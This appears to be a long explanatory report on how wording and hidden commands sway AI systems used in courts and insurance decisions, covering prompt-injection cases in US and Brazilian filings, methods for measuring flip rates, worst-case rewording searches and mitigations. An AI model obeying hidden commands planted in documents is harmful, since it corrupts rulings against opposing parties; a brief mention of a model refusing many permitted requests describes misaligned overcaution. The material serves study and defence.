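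The plaintiff told Koebler that he had been conducting an "audit". He argued that if the court used no AI, nobody would ever discover the text, and if it did, an AI system would encounter the text and so confirm that the court was using one. In fact, the court used no AI and a person found the text. The defence is also weak because a system that followed the instruction without reporting it would have helped him, and the court would have learned nothing. An audit could also have used a harmless message instead of a request to take his side.

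### The Brazilian filings

Brazil has had many more known cases. The most widely reported came from a labour court in Parauapebas, Pará, where a judge fined two lawyers R$84,200 (about $16,000). Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* reports that the court's AI tools flagged the concealed text. DOL's *Decisão judicial do Pará sobre uso de IA vira referência nos EUA* (2026) adds that the decision has since become a reference in a US case.

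The lawyers may have been targeting an AI system that their opponent would use to draft a reply, rather than the court's AI. As Correio Braziliense quotes it, the text told an AI to contest the petition superficially and not to challenge the documents, whatever other command it received. Contesting a petition is the defendant's job. The lawyers rejected the fine and said that they had meant to protect their client "from AI itself". If the opponent's AI was the target, even a court that uses no AI could rule on a defence that a hidden command had weakened.

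Correio Braziliense describes two further cases, and Macia (2026), in *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso*, describes the first one at Brazil's Supreme Court:

| Court | What the hidden text sought | Who found it | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| São Paulo state court | Free legal aid, urgent relief and service on the defendant, a bank | The court, with its own AI tools | The judge demanded an explanation |
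| Ibirité, Minas Gerais | Summaries favouring the claimant over a bank | The bank's lawyers | A fine of R$8,100 |
| Supreme Court | Success for the lawyer's client on appeal | The court's technology office | Two justices voted for a fine of R$3,242 |

The hidden text in the Supreme Court filing was more argument than command. Two identical passages, over more than 400 words, set out the case for the lawyer's client and suggested the outcome. They would have been ordinary advocacy if he had printed them visibly. The lawyer took responsibility and said he had acted out of distress because the lower courts had not examined his point. Justice Cristiano Zanin referred him to the bar and to federal prosecutors, but said that he does not use AI in his own analyses, so there was probably no AI system for the text to influence.

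The São Paulo case is less reassuring. The law firm filed its petition in 2025, and the court found the command in May 2026. For at least four months, any AI tool that sorted or summarised the petition would have received the command without a human noticing. The discovery doesn't show whether any tool processed the petition or, if one did, whether it obeyed the command. The firm said many people had worked on its filings and that it was investigating where the text came from.

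Penalties have continued. In the state of Paraíba, an appeal judge refused to suspend fines totalling R$32,800 (PB Agora, *Caso inédito*, 2026), and the bar suspended two lawyers while it investigated them (PB Agora, *Advogados da PB são suspensos por suspeita de tentarem manipular IA*, 2026). A Supreme Court justice imposed another fine, of R$5,000 (Maia, *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection*, 2026). By then the National Council of Justice had approved guidance against hidden commands (Macia, *CNJ aprova orientações para combater comandos ocultos à IA em petições*, 2026).

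The only count of filings with hidden commands comes from Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ), which opened an internal inquiry in May. By November it had found at least 40, according to Veja's *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (2026).

### A judge's note to AI agents

A US judge has since addressed AI systems openly. At a hearing on 12 November 2026 in *Huffman v. U.S. Steel*, an Illinois employment case, a lawyer typed Judge Nancy Rosenstengel's questions into his phone and read out the AI's replies. She wrote that he was "almost entirely dependent on it to address the court" (Davis, 2026, *Federal judge says no to lawyers using chatbots in courtroom*). Her order of 30 November imposed no sanction, but she changed her courtroom rules to bar AI during oral argument and trial. The lawyer maintained that he had used it responsibly.

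In the order's last footnote, the judge addresses "any AI agent reading this order". According to Radar Digital's *US judge bans AI in hearings and warns chatbots*, the judge asks such systems to warn users who request legal analysis during a hearing or trial that courts generally frown on the practice, and to refer them to the local rules and the presiding judge. Law professor Eugene Volokh writes in Reason that it isn't clear the footnote will affect any AI program.

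The footnote is very different from the concealed commands because anyone can read and criticise it. For a language model, though, both are instructions that appear in a document instead of coming from the operator or the user. A system trained to ignore concealed commands would quite possibly ignore Rosenstengel's request as well.

### Wording that nobody needs to hide

A planted command is an immaterial change, but it is also an attempt to direct the system, and its purpose is clear to anyone who finds it. Courts could therefore punish these lawyers without showing that any AI had followed the command.

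Ordinary phrasing leaves no such evidence. If a claimant writes "right away" instead of "immediately" and the ruling flips, the words are visible and break no rule, and the claimant may not have known they mattered. Even if a party had tested hundreds of phrasings on a similar model, the filing would not show it. The known cases suggest that some litigants want to influence a court's AI badly enough to risk a fine, and they have at least as much reason to try a less risky method.

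So the known cases of hidden commands are almost no help in estimating how often irrelevant wording changes real rulings. They don't reliably show how common hidden commands are, either. The STJ found 40 filings, but there were about 80 if its search caught half of them and about 400 if it caught a tenth. Some of the discoveries also depended on luck, such as an alert employee in Connecticut or an opponent's law firm in Minas Gerais.

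No public dataset appears to let outsiders calculate a flip rate for any AI system now working in a court or an arbitration service. A flip rate requires results from at least two versions of the same file, and a published ruling gives the result for only one. Brazil's mandatory logs may show that a judge used AI on a case, but that alone doesn't show what the system would have drafted from a paraphrased file. The rates researchers have published come from instructions and case files they assembled themselves, which may be easier or harder than real ones.

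## How can the likelihood of a changed ruling be measured?

An insurer that wants to know how often irrelevant wording changes its own system's rulings can measure the rate in six steps:

1. Draw cases at random from the files the system decides in practice.
2. Write several rewordings of each case, varying the instruction, the question, the account of the facts and the order of the material.
3. Ask people who know the rule to confirm that each rewording is immaterial, before they see any rulings.
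4. Submit every version many times, including the original, with the same model, settings and surrounding software as in real use.
5. Add changes that ought to reverse the ruling, and count how often they do.
6. Report the results separately for close and clear cases.

### Sampling the cases and sorting them by margin

Many researchers deliberately chose hard cases, such as the split appeals Suttle and Lillis used and the closely matched answers Yagubyan used. Testing hard cases is a sensible way to find a weakness, but the resulting rate of changed rulings is a poor guide to the rate in a caseload of mostly routine claims.

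A random sample of real files avoids the problem, and reporting the results by margin lets other people use them too. Suppose a rewording flips 0.2% of an insurer's clear claims and 15% of its close ones. If one claim in ten is close, the overall rate is 1.7%. A court that hears only the disputes the insurer couldn't settle might have close cases half the time, and the same rewording would then flip 7.6% of the court's cases if it used the same system. The court can work out this rate from the separate figures for clear and close claims, but not from the insurer's average.

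To sort the cases, the tester can submit each original text repeatedly and count how often each side wins. These runs should be separate from the runs used to count flips. Yagubyan called a question hard if its rulings varied in at least 10% of runs, then reported that rulings varied in 23.6% of runs on hard questions and 2.9% on easy ones. Some of that gap comes from using the same runs to sort and to measure, because a question that received a few odd rulings by chance went into the hard group, and those rulings then raised the group's average.

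### Checking that a rewording is immaterial

Testers usually have a language model write the paraphrases, since a thorough test may need thousands. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had people check 4,452 paraphrases by GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model. When the models were asked only to switch sentences between active and passive voice, 33% of GPT-4o's paraphrases and 39% of the DeepSeek model's were valid. To count as valid, a paraphrase also had to sound natural and leave every other word unchanged. Most of the invalid paraphrases failed because they didn't follow the instructions, so the share that changed the meaning was much smaller than these figures suggest.

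Filtering helps a great deal. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, people reviewed about 1,250 paraphrases that had passed automatic checks and confirmed that more than 92% in each of the four question sets kept the original meaning. The sets contained mathematics problems and factual questions, where a change of meaning is easier to spot than in an insurance clause. Even a few bad paraphrases can distort a test. If 5% of the paraphrases alter a material fact and the system rightly changes its ruling each time, they add 5 percentage points to the flip rate, nearly as much as the whole effect of rewording on the true-or-false task in *JudgeSense*.

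Text-similarity software can't measure how likely a rewording is to change a ruling. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote four rewordings of each instruction for AI graders. A standard program gave the pairs of wordings an average similarity of 0.93 out of 1, but more similar pairs did not produce more consistent verdicts. Human annotators gave the pairs an average of 76 out of 100 for how closely they asked for the same task, so some pairs may have differed in what they asked for.

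*Brittlebench* (2026) counts a change as harmless if the correct answer stays the same and the text keeps everything needed to reach it. This works for exam questions, but disputed claims have no answer key, so checkers have to ask whether the rule gives any reason to treat the two versions differently. For a reworded instruction, they could compare the versions on the six points that Weng and colleagues' annotators used to compare rules, such as scope and burden of proof. The checkers shouldn't know how the system ruled, because someone who knows that a paraphrase flipped the ruling will look harder for a difference in meaning.

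A faulty test can also make every model look inconsistent. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of their benchmark partly because one instruction asked whether a text contained errors while the others asked whether it was correct. A grader that answered both questions correctly said "no" to one and "yes" to the other, and the scoring counted this as a flip. They noticed the fault because the apparent flip rate was nearly the same for every model, which suggested that the flips came from the test.

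### Removing chance

Subtracting run-to-run variation removes the flips that would have happened anyway, but the number left over is easy to misread.

Suppose party A wins with probability p under one wording and q under another. If the tester runs each wording once, the two rulings disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the first wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of those last two is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting it from the first expression leaves:

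disagreement between wordings − average disagreement within them = (p − q)²

Suppose Party A wins 70% of the time under the first wording (p = 0.7) and 50% under the second (q = 0.5). The two wordings then disagree 50% of the time. Runs of the first wording disagree with each other 42% of the time and runs of the second 50%, for an average of 46%. The rewording therefore adds only 4 points of disagreement, even though it lowers Party A's chance of winning by 20 points. The tester has to repeat both wordings, because repeating only the first would put the added disagreement at 8 points, and repeating only the second would put it at zero.

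A system that always gives the same ruling on the same text would also have an average excess of 4 points if the new wording reversed its ruling in 4% of cases. The parties in those cases would get the opposite result and the other 96% would be unaffected, whereas in the first system every party's chances move by 20 points if every case behaves like the example.

It is therefore better to estimate p and q for each case and report the difference between them. However, chance creates gaps even where the wording has no effect. If every case is a coin toss under both wordings, 20 runs of each will still show an average gap of about 13 percentage points, ignoring direction. To account for this, the tester can run the original wording in two separate batches and report the gap between the batches alongside the gap between the wordings.

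Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe a way to test a single case. They designed it for free text, but it is simpler for rulings. Suppose party A wins 14 of 20 runs under the original wording and 10 of 20 under the new one. The tester pools the 40 rulings, splits them at random into two groups of 20, and repeats this many times. About a third of the random splits produce a gap of four wins or more, so the observed gap is weak evidence that the wording had any effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop in party A's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.5, the tester would need about 90 runs of each wording.

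Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to zero to remove noise, unless zero is the setting the tester wants to study, because doing so changes the system's behaviour. For example, if a rewording moves the log-odds for party A from 0.3 to −0.3, the excess disagreement is 100 points at temperature zero but only about 2 points at a temperature of one. Each result is correct for its own setting but would be badly wrong for an operator who used the other.

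Some runs produce no ruling. In *JudgeSense*, a Claude Sonnet model declined about a quarter of the requests to compare medical passages, while other models declined none of them. Bellibatlu and colleagues reported refusals separately from their main score. They also counted how often a model refused one wording of a request but answered the other. That count would matter to a claimant, because a file the system refuses to decide may wait weeks for a person to decide it.

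### Comparing with ordinary edits and material changes

Ruling out chance shows that an edit affected the rulings, but not which part of the edit was responsible. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence without changing the gender, it changed 14.1% of its answers. The model may therefore have been reacting to the change in wording rather than to gender.

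They then reanalysed a study in which Gourabathina and colleagues had altered patients' messages to a doctor. They compared each alteration with a paraphrase that changed a similar share of the text. Of 24 combinations of alteration, question and model, 14 had a larger effect than run-to-run variation, but only two of those 14 had a larger effect than the paraphrase. No gender change had a larger effect than the paraphrase. This weakens the case that gender in particular swayed those models, though the reanalysis covers only two Llama models and 100 patients. The changes in advice are still a fault, because neither kind of edit should have mattered, but deleting gender from the files would not make such a system's advice consistent.

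The share of rulings that change also depends on how much of the text is edited. Asked whether a patient could manage at home, the smaller Llama model changed about 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text and 14% when it altered 60%. A test that uses only light edits will make a system look steadier than one that rewrites whole paragraphs, so a flip rate means little unless the report also states how much of the text changed.

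The test also needs changes that should alter the ruling, because otherwise a system that always rules "covered" would pass. For an insurance claim, the tester might move the date of the burst pipe to a week after the policy expired. People who know the rule should agree beforehand that the change is enough to reverse the outcome, since a fact can be relevant without being decisive. Yang and colleagues checked their method in a similar way. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, the two models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time. Adding a year to the patient's age, which should not change the answer to that question, had almost no effect.

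### What each measure hides

Researchers have summarised their results in several ways, and the choice can make the same system look steady or unsteady.

| Measure | What it counts | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | Cases in which the ruling differs between two versions | Chance, the direction of the flips, and shifts too small to change a ruling |
| *JudgeSense* score, after subtraction | Agreement between two wordings, minus agreement between identical runs | Moderate shifts, which squaring makes look small, and their direction |
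| Agreement across several wordings | How consistently all the wordings produce the same ruling | Which wording caused the disagreement |
| Distance between answer distributions | How far the probabilities of the outcomes move | Whether anybody's ruling changes |
| Change in accuracy | The difference in the number of correct rulings | Flips that cancel out, and switches between wrong answers |

"Flip rate" has more than one meaning. Yagubyan uses it for the share of runs that differ from the majority ruling on the same text. If party A wins 70% of runs, that rate is 30%, but two runs picked at random disagree 42% of the time. Flip rates from two studies are directly comparable only if both studies use the same measure.

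A plain flip rate also treats flips in both directions alike. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) compares each AI grader's decision on noisy text with its decision on the clean version, then tests whether the flips favour one direction. Suppose an insurer's test finds 30 flips. If 15 favour the insurer and 15 favour claimants, the wording makes rulings inconsistent but favours neither side on average. If 27 favour the insurer, the flip rate is the same, but the wording works against claimants as a group.

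Agreement across wordings depends on how many the tester tries. If each wording independently has a 10% chance of producing the less likely ruling, two wordings give the same ruling 82% of the time, but nine do so only 39% of the time. Agreement also depends on the balance of outcomes, because a system that nearly always rules the same way will show high agreement by default. Subasic and colleagues found more identical verdicts on yes-or-no questions than on rating scales (32% against 14%). After they corrected for the agreement expected by chance, the rating scales scored higher, at 0.28 against 0.21 for yes-or-no questions, where 1 is perfect agreement.

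They also used this kind of score to compare models with people. Ten annotators graded material under the same reworded instructions and scored 0.80. The models scored 0.89 when the instruction stayed the same, but with reworded instructions they scored 0.24 in one of the paper's summaries and 0.40 in another. This is better evidence than the comparison of opinions about tacos, because both the people and the models worked from several wordings. It suggests those models were more sensitive to phrasing than careful people are. However, the annotators were experienced freelancers chosen for their record, and the researchers work for Upwork, a company that connects businesses with freelancers.

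The distance between distributions can reveal shifts too small to flip an answer. Yang and colleagues gave a Qwen model thousands of short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. But this change flipped only 0.7% more of the answers than a paraphrase did, because the model gave nearly all its answers an extremely high probability. The flip rate alone would suggest almost no bias, yet the same shift could change the answer in a case where the log-odds favored "professor" by only 0.3. However, this measure requires the probabilities behind the answer, which some companies don't provide and which are of little use for a model that reasons before ruling.

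Accuracy is the least suitable measure for rulings, because it requires a right answer for every case and because newly correct answers can offset newly wrong ones. Chataigner and colleagues found that paraphrasing lowered one Llama model's accuracy on a test of social bias by only 0.12% relative to the original. But making the text more formal raised its accuracy by 1.92%, and swapping in synonyms lowered it by 1.6%.

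### Average risk and worst-case risk

All these measures describe average risk, the chance that a random rewording flips the ruling. But a party that can try many versions cares about the most favourable one. Its chance of success is the worst-case risk, the chance that at least one of many rewordings flips the ruling, which can be much higher than the average risk.

Suppose the margin is 1.0 in log-odds, so the system favours one party by 73% to 27%. Each rewording adds a random shift, normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. At temperature zero, the ruling flips only if the shift against the favoured party is more than 1.0, or two standard deviations, which happens 2.3% of the time. If a party tries 100 rewordings and their shifts are independent, the chance that none flips the ruling is 0.977^100, or about 10%, so the chance that at least one does is about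 90%.

The margin matters greatly here:

| Margin in log-odds | One random rewording | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 82% | Over 99.9% |
| 1.0 | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 0.13% | 1.3% | 13% |
| 2.0 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% |

A system can therefore pass an ordinary test with a flip rate of 2% and still be easy to manipulate in moderately close cases. In clear cases, even 100 rewordings will rarely change the ruling, provided that no single phrase has an unusually large effect. The normal distribution assumes that such large effects are extremely rare, but nobody has established this for real systems.

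Assuming that the shifts are independent also overstates the searcher's chance of success, because rewordings of the same text tend to resemble each other. If any two shifts had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of success with a margin of 1.0 would fall from 90% to about 38%, which is still more than 16 times the average risk.

The nine-form test by Purushothama and colleagues shows a similar gap in real data. On average, a form differed from the majority ruling 32% of the time, but at least one of the nine forms differed from it in 99.6% of model-dispute pairs.

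To measure worst-case risk, a tester has to search for a wording that flips the ruling, as a party to the case would. The tester tries a fixed number of immaterial rewordings of a case and records whether any of them flips the ruling. The tester then has to test any successful wording in a fresh set of runs, because the flip may have happened by chance. If a system departs from its usual ruling in 2% of runs on identical text, 100 attempts will produce at least one departure 87% of the time, even if none of the rewordings has any effect.

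A failed search also doesn't show that no rewording can flip the ruling. A random sample with no flips puts an upper limit on the average flip rate, but that limit doesn't apply to a rewording that somebody picks deliberately. Text written specifically to sway AI graders can do so, and a determined party may search longer or more cleverly than the tester did. A report of such a test should therefore state the effort behind it, for example "no flip in 200 attempts per case by a tester with a copy of the model".

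### How many cases and runs are enough?

If a tester finds no flips in 300 independent trials, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, 300 trials would contain no flips about 5% of the time, so the tester can't rule it out at the usual 95% confidence level. When there are no flips, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. An insurer with 10,000 claims could therefore find no flips in 300 trials and still have about 100 flipped rulings. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) uses the exact version of this calculation, which also works when the tester finds some flips.

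Estimating a rate precisely takes more trials. If 5% of 300 cases flip, the margin of error is about 2.5 points either way, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 1,800 cases. Detecting a small effect on top of chance variation is even harder. If rulings differ 6% of the time on identical texts and 10% of the time on reworded ones, a tester needs about 720 comparisons of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that does these calculations and can account for some cases being harder than others for every system.

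These numbers are correct only if the trials are independent, and ten rewordings of one claim are not. If the claim is clear, all ten will probably leave the ruling unchanged. A tester who tries ten rewordings on each of 30 claims has 300 trials, but in the extreme case, where the claim alone determines the result, they provide only as much information as 30 independent trials. If no rulings flip, the upper limit on the flip rate is then nearly 10% instead of 1%. The tester can correct for this by treating each claim as the unit when calculating the uncertainty, which statisticians call clustering.

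Correcting for clustering can change the estimated error a lot or very little. Miller found that on one reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for clustering tripled the standard error. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped their items by the document or question they came from, their intervals hardly changed. A tester can't know in advance how large the correction will be, so the report should give the number of separate cases as well as the number of trials.

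Extra cases usually improve an estimate of the average rate more than extra runs do. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Answering each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average score by a third, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Repeats are more useful for measuring how close a call an individual case is. In Yagubyan's test, a single run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 runs to reach 95% on average, though even 50 were too few for the less stable questions.

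Testing many phrases also raises the chance of a false positive. If a tester tests 20 harmless phrases, each at the 5% significance level, on average one will look harmful by chance. *evalci* applies standard corrections to every comparison the tester made, including those the tester might otherwise have left out of the report.

### What a court or agency should demand

A statement that a system is "98% consistent" tells a court almost nothing. Before relying on such a figure, the court should ask for a report that contains:

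- **The system tested:** the exact version of the model, the full instruction, the temperature and reasoning settings, and the software around the model, all matching those in use.
- **The cases:** where they came from, how the tester selected them, and how many separate cases there were.
- **The rewordings:** every kind of change tried, how much text each one altered, who confirmed that it was immaterial, and how many rewordings the checkers rejected.
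- **The effect of wording:** the change in each side's chance of winning and the flip rate, next to the same figures for identical text, with margins of error clustered by case.
- **The breakdown:** results for close and clear cases, and the number of flips in favour of each kind of party.
- **The response to material changes:** how often the ruling changed when it should have.
- **Missing rulings:** refusals and unreadable answers under each wording.
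- **The worst case:** how many attempts the tester made per case, with what access, and how many cases flipped on fresh runs.

The agency should set the pass mark before the test begins. Bellibatlu and colleagues admit that they chose 2 points as their smallest meaningful effect after seeing the first model's results. The effect clearly exceeded 2 points in two of their four tasks, but clearly exceeded 5 points in only one. An agency may reasonably want a stricter limit for prison sentences than for small insurance claims, and a seller who already knows the results shouldn't propose that limit.

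It should also ask for the individual rulings. Bellibatlu and colleagues published more than 31,000 records of single model calls, so anyone can recalculate their scores with a different measure or pass mark. If the case files are confidential, an independent tester could hold the records and publish only the totals.

The results apply only to the system tested, so the operator should repeat at least part of the test whenever it changes the instruction or the supplier updates the model. Some updates happen without notice, but an operator can watch for them by submitting the same close cases every week and comparing how often each side wins.

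## What makes rulings steadier, and at what cost?

Operators who find that wording flips their system's rulings can try to reduce the effect, average it out, or identify the affected cases and send them to a person. Changing the instruction is the easiest thing to try.

### Warnings and longer reasoning

Bessis and colleagues reversed the order of the evidence in criminal cases and also tried adding advice to the instruction. Telling the models to reason carefully reduced the order effect slightly in GPT-4o but made no reliable difference in GPT-5.2. When the advice also told them to be ready to justify their ratings, it made no reliable difference in GPT-4o but nearly doubled the effect in GPT-5.2, from about 0.4 points to 0.8 on a ten-point scale. An operator who tested that advice only on GPT-4o, the older model, would have missed this increase.

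None of the advice mentioned the order of the evidence, so a specific warning might work better. But it would cover only the change it named, and many changes that flip rulings are ones nobody would think to list.

Longer reasoning has had mixed results. GPT-5 was fairly steady on insurance questions when it reasoned first, but extra reasoning made little difference to how often GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the winner when the arguments swapped places. Liao and colleagues found that telling graders to reason in a structured way did not reliably stop them from contradicting themselves when they checked many rules at once. Reasoning probably helps most when the model would otherwise misread the question. When both sides have sound arguments, it may only give the model better reasons for the side the wording already favoured.

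### Training and clearer rules

A developer can also train a model on pairs of texts that mean the same thing and penalise it for answering them differently. *Position* (2026) describes this approach for paraphrases and suggests extending it to other irrelevant changes, such as details about the user or the length of the prompt. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) proposes a training method that needs no answer key, which would suit disputes with no agreed right answer. As with testing, though, training also needs pairs in which a material fact changes and the ruling should change too.

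Liao and colleagues report that further training and clearer rules both made graders more consistent. A clearer rule probably works by widening the margin. If Snell's policy had stated that landscaping excludes installing play equipment, almost no phrasing of the question would have led to a ruling that he was covered. An insurer can make that change in next year's policies, but not in policies it has already sold, and a court can't rewrite a statute to make its software more consistent.

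Another method corrects the model's confidence afterwards, without changing the model. Suppose a grader is 80% confident in the first answer whenever that answer is much longer, but people prefer it only 65% of the time. The correction lowers the 80% to 65%. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies such corrections to many groups of cases at once and reports less bias and better predictions of human preferences on five datasets. The method can correct a bias that nobody has identified, but only if its numerical description of the text captures the pattern of errors.

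This correction needs a record of right answers. An insurer could use its past decisions, but the system would then learn any mistakes in them. The correction also works on averages, so it can remove a general preference for the side listed first without stopping individual rulings from flipping in both directions.

### Voting over several wordings

An operator can put the same question in several ways and take the majority ruling. Suppose that, for a given case, each wording has a 20% chance of producing the ruling the system gives less often. If the nine wordings err independently, at least five of them must go that way to change the majority, which happens about 2% of the time. The benefit depends heavily on how close the case is:

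| Chance of the less common ruling with one wording | With a majority of nine independent wordings |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09% |
| 20% | 2% |
| 35% | 17% |
| 45% | 38% |

Voting therefore helps least in the closest cases, which need it most.

Different wordings also lead to some of the same errors. Suppose that all nine versions list the insurer's argument last, and that in 10% of cases this is enough to flip the ruling under every version. In the other 90%, the ruling under each version flips independently 11% of the time. A single wording still flips the ruling in 20% of cases overall, but the majority ruling flips in about 10% instead of 2%, and adding more versions of the same kind can't bring that below 10%. A phrase that a party plants in the case file could have the same effect, because it stays in place however the operator rewords the question. The vote would have to cover rewordings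 of the file as well.

A majority vote can hide that a model is ignoring the case. In the nine-form insurance test, a model that always answered "yes" or "A" would split five to four on every dispute, and the majority ruling would look perfectly steady.

Subasic and colleagues tested voting with five wordings of each grading instruction. On three datasets, scores from the original wording correlated with human scores at 0.42 to 0.49. For scores that more than half of the wordings agreed on, the correlations were 0.55 to 0.63, but this excludes items without a majority. When the researchers included those items by using their average scores, the correlations were 0.51 to 0.61. They did not test whether repeating one wording five times would have worked as well, so some of the gain may come from repetition.

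On yes-or-no questions, the ruling from the original wording already matched the majority 94.7% of the time, so voting would have changed about one ruling in twenty. On rating scales, 41% of items had no majority even with five wordings. Using five wordings also cost about five times as much as using one. Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict which items needed more than one wording. This reduced the average to about two calls per item and kept 86% of the full vote's decisions.

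### Panels of different models

A panel of different models should help where the models have different weaknesses. A party who rehearses on one model would also need wording that sways most of the panel. But models share some weaknesses, as the split appeals showed.

Subasic and colleagues found that combining one model's votes across several wordings gave more reliable grades than combining votes from several models, or varying both wording and model. They caution that their method treats the votes as independent, which may be wrong when they all come from one model.

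Panels raise a further problem because models can disagree about substance, as five AI systems did about breaking contracts. A panel of such systems would give steady rulings as long as its members stayed the same, but replacing one could change the outcome for a whole class of disputes. The choice of members may therefore affect rulings more than any rewording does.

### Rewriting the case file

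An operator can remove the style from each side's account instead of asking the model to ignore it. A separate program could turn each account into a standard list of dates, events, claims and evidence, so that typing errors, dialect and dramatic prose would not reach the model that decides.

Rewriting a case in neutral language may remove evidence, such as the doubt in a witness's "I think he hit me". A language model would probably do the rewriting, and the original wording can affect what it keeps, so the instability may only move to an earlier step. Neutrally worded facts can also be one-sided. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) argues that the facts in written criminal judgments tend to follow the prosecution's account, and that models trained on them inherit a bias towards guilt. It proposes adding a second AI system that acts as a defence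 lawyer and raises doubts, such as whether the defendant acted in self-defence.

Who controls the rewriting matters most when the operator is also a party. An insurer that summarises a claimant's story before ruling on it can decide the claim by leaving details out. The claimant should at least be able to see and correct the summary, as the parties can in the American Arbitration Association's system. For judges' own reading, Nielsen and colleagues suggest a milder alternative, software that highlights the important passages while keeping the whole document.

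### Fixing the question in advance

If an operator fixes and publishes its instruction before any cases arrive, nobody can keep rephrasing the question until the answer suits them, and any quirks of the wording apply to everyone. The ruling still depends on the wording, though, and there may be no best one. Subasic and colleagues compared five instructions, and the original ranked third or fourth for agreement with people, but the differences were tiny and the top version varied by dataset.

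Publishing the wording also lets parties rehearse more accurately, but an operator could reduce that risk by publishing fifty approved wordings and drawing a few at random for each case. A party would then need an account that worked with most of them.

Courts that use AI for single questions need better records too. Nielsen and colleagues argue that ordinary chat windows are badly suited to judging because they show only one answer, which hides how much the answers vary. They recommend existing open-source tools that run a query many times, save every result and show the results side by side. A judge who sees seven answers in favor of coverage and five against is less likely to mistake the first answer for the ordinary meaning of a word.

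### Sending disagreements to a person

Disagreement between wordings is also a useful warning. An operator could run five wordings of each case, accept unanimous rulings, and send the rest to a person. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 claims are clear, and each wording has a 1% chance of producing the less common ruling. For the other 1,000, which are close, the chance is 20%. If the wordings vary independently, about 440 clear claims and 670 close ones would go to a person, or 11% of the total. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take about 560 hours.

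If the system makes the same error under every wording, the case would still pass as unanimous. When a case does reach a person, referral protects the parties better if she decides before seeing the system's draft, because Nielsen and colleagues warn that even one bad answer can anchor a reader's thinking. In the arbitration association's system, the person sees the draft first. Suttle quotes its chief technology officer, who describes the human's role as to "review and validate the AI's output".

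Written reasons and a right of appeal are a weak remedy for rulings that flip in close cases, but they can preserve accountability, which steadier rulings can't provide. Suttle points out that when a model makes the decision, nobody is accountable for it in the way a judge is.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. AI that helps courts interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, is high-risk because, according to *Recital 61* of the Act, bias, errors and opacity could damage the right to a fair trial. The European Commission says that a system that drafts decisions in small claims cases, for example, does not qualify for the Act's exemptions because its work is so close to the decision. Similar systems used in arbitration can also be high-risk. An insurer is not a judicial authority, so this category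 would not cover its handling of a claim like Snell's.

The Act's 2024 text requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and to withstand inputs designed to make them err. Suppliers must tell operators what level of robustness they have tested. A person must be able to oversee and override the system. Operators must tell people when the system helps make decisions about them, and someone harmed by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role. The Act sets no maximum flip rate, and a supplier could test robustness without rewording a case.

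These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law signed on 8 July (EUR-Lex, 2026). The new date for the group that includes courts is 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Technical standards could define "appropriate" in measurable terms, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time.

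Courts can act without waiting for these rules. Suttle mentions that Quebec courts recently annulled an arbitration award that an AI system appeared to have largely drafted, and that guidelines for Irish judges caution against relying on AI for legal analysis.

### What a steadier system may lose

A system can become steadier by responding less to wording or by responding less to everything, including good arguments. Suppose the merits favour an insurer by 0.5 in log-odds. A rewording can add up to 0.6 for the policyholder, which is enough to change the ruling, and a good new legal argument would add 1.5. If training cuts the effect of the rewording to 0.1, the rewording no longer changes the ruling, but the new argument still does. If training instead makes the model more confident in its first view, so that the insurer leads by 2.0, neither the rewording nor the new argument changes the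 ruling. A test that used only immaterial changes would give both systems a perfect score.

A grader can give steady rulings and still overlook changes that matter. Some graders kept nearly all their verdicts after harmless edits but missed most of the edits that should have changed the verdict.

A ruling can be steady and still wrong. In the car accident case, GPT-4.1 consistently failed to apply the rule that should have decided half of the versions, and a vote over repeated runs would not have corrected the error. A consistent mistake is easier to find than a random one, but until someone finds it, every party in the same position loses.

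### Rules or discretion?

How much anything besides the rule should affect a system's rulings depends on what one expects of a judge. Formalists argue that parties can plan around rules only if judges apply them, and that considering sympathy and policy lets judges favour whomever they like. Posner and Saran illustrate this argument with a 2018 study of bail by Kleinberg and colleagues. New York law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court. A statistical model predicted that risk better than the judges did, and using it could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no more crime. Part of the model's advantage came from judges departing from the statute, since many also weighed the seriousness of the crime and public safety.

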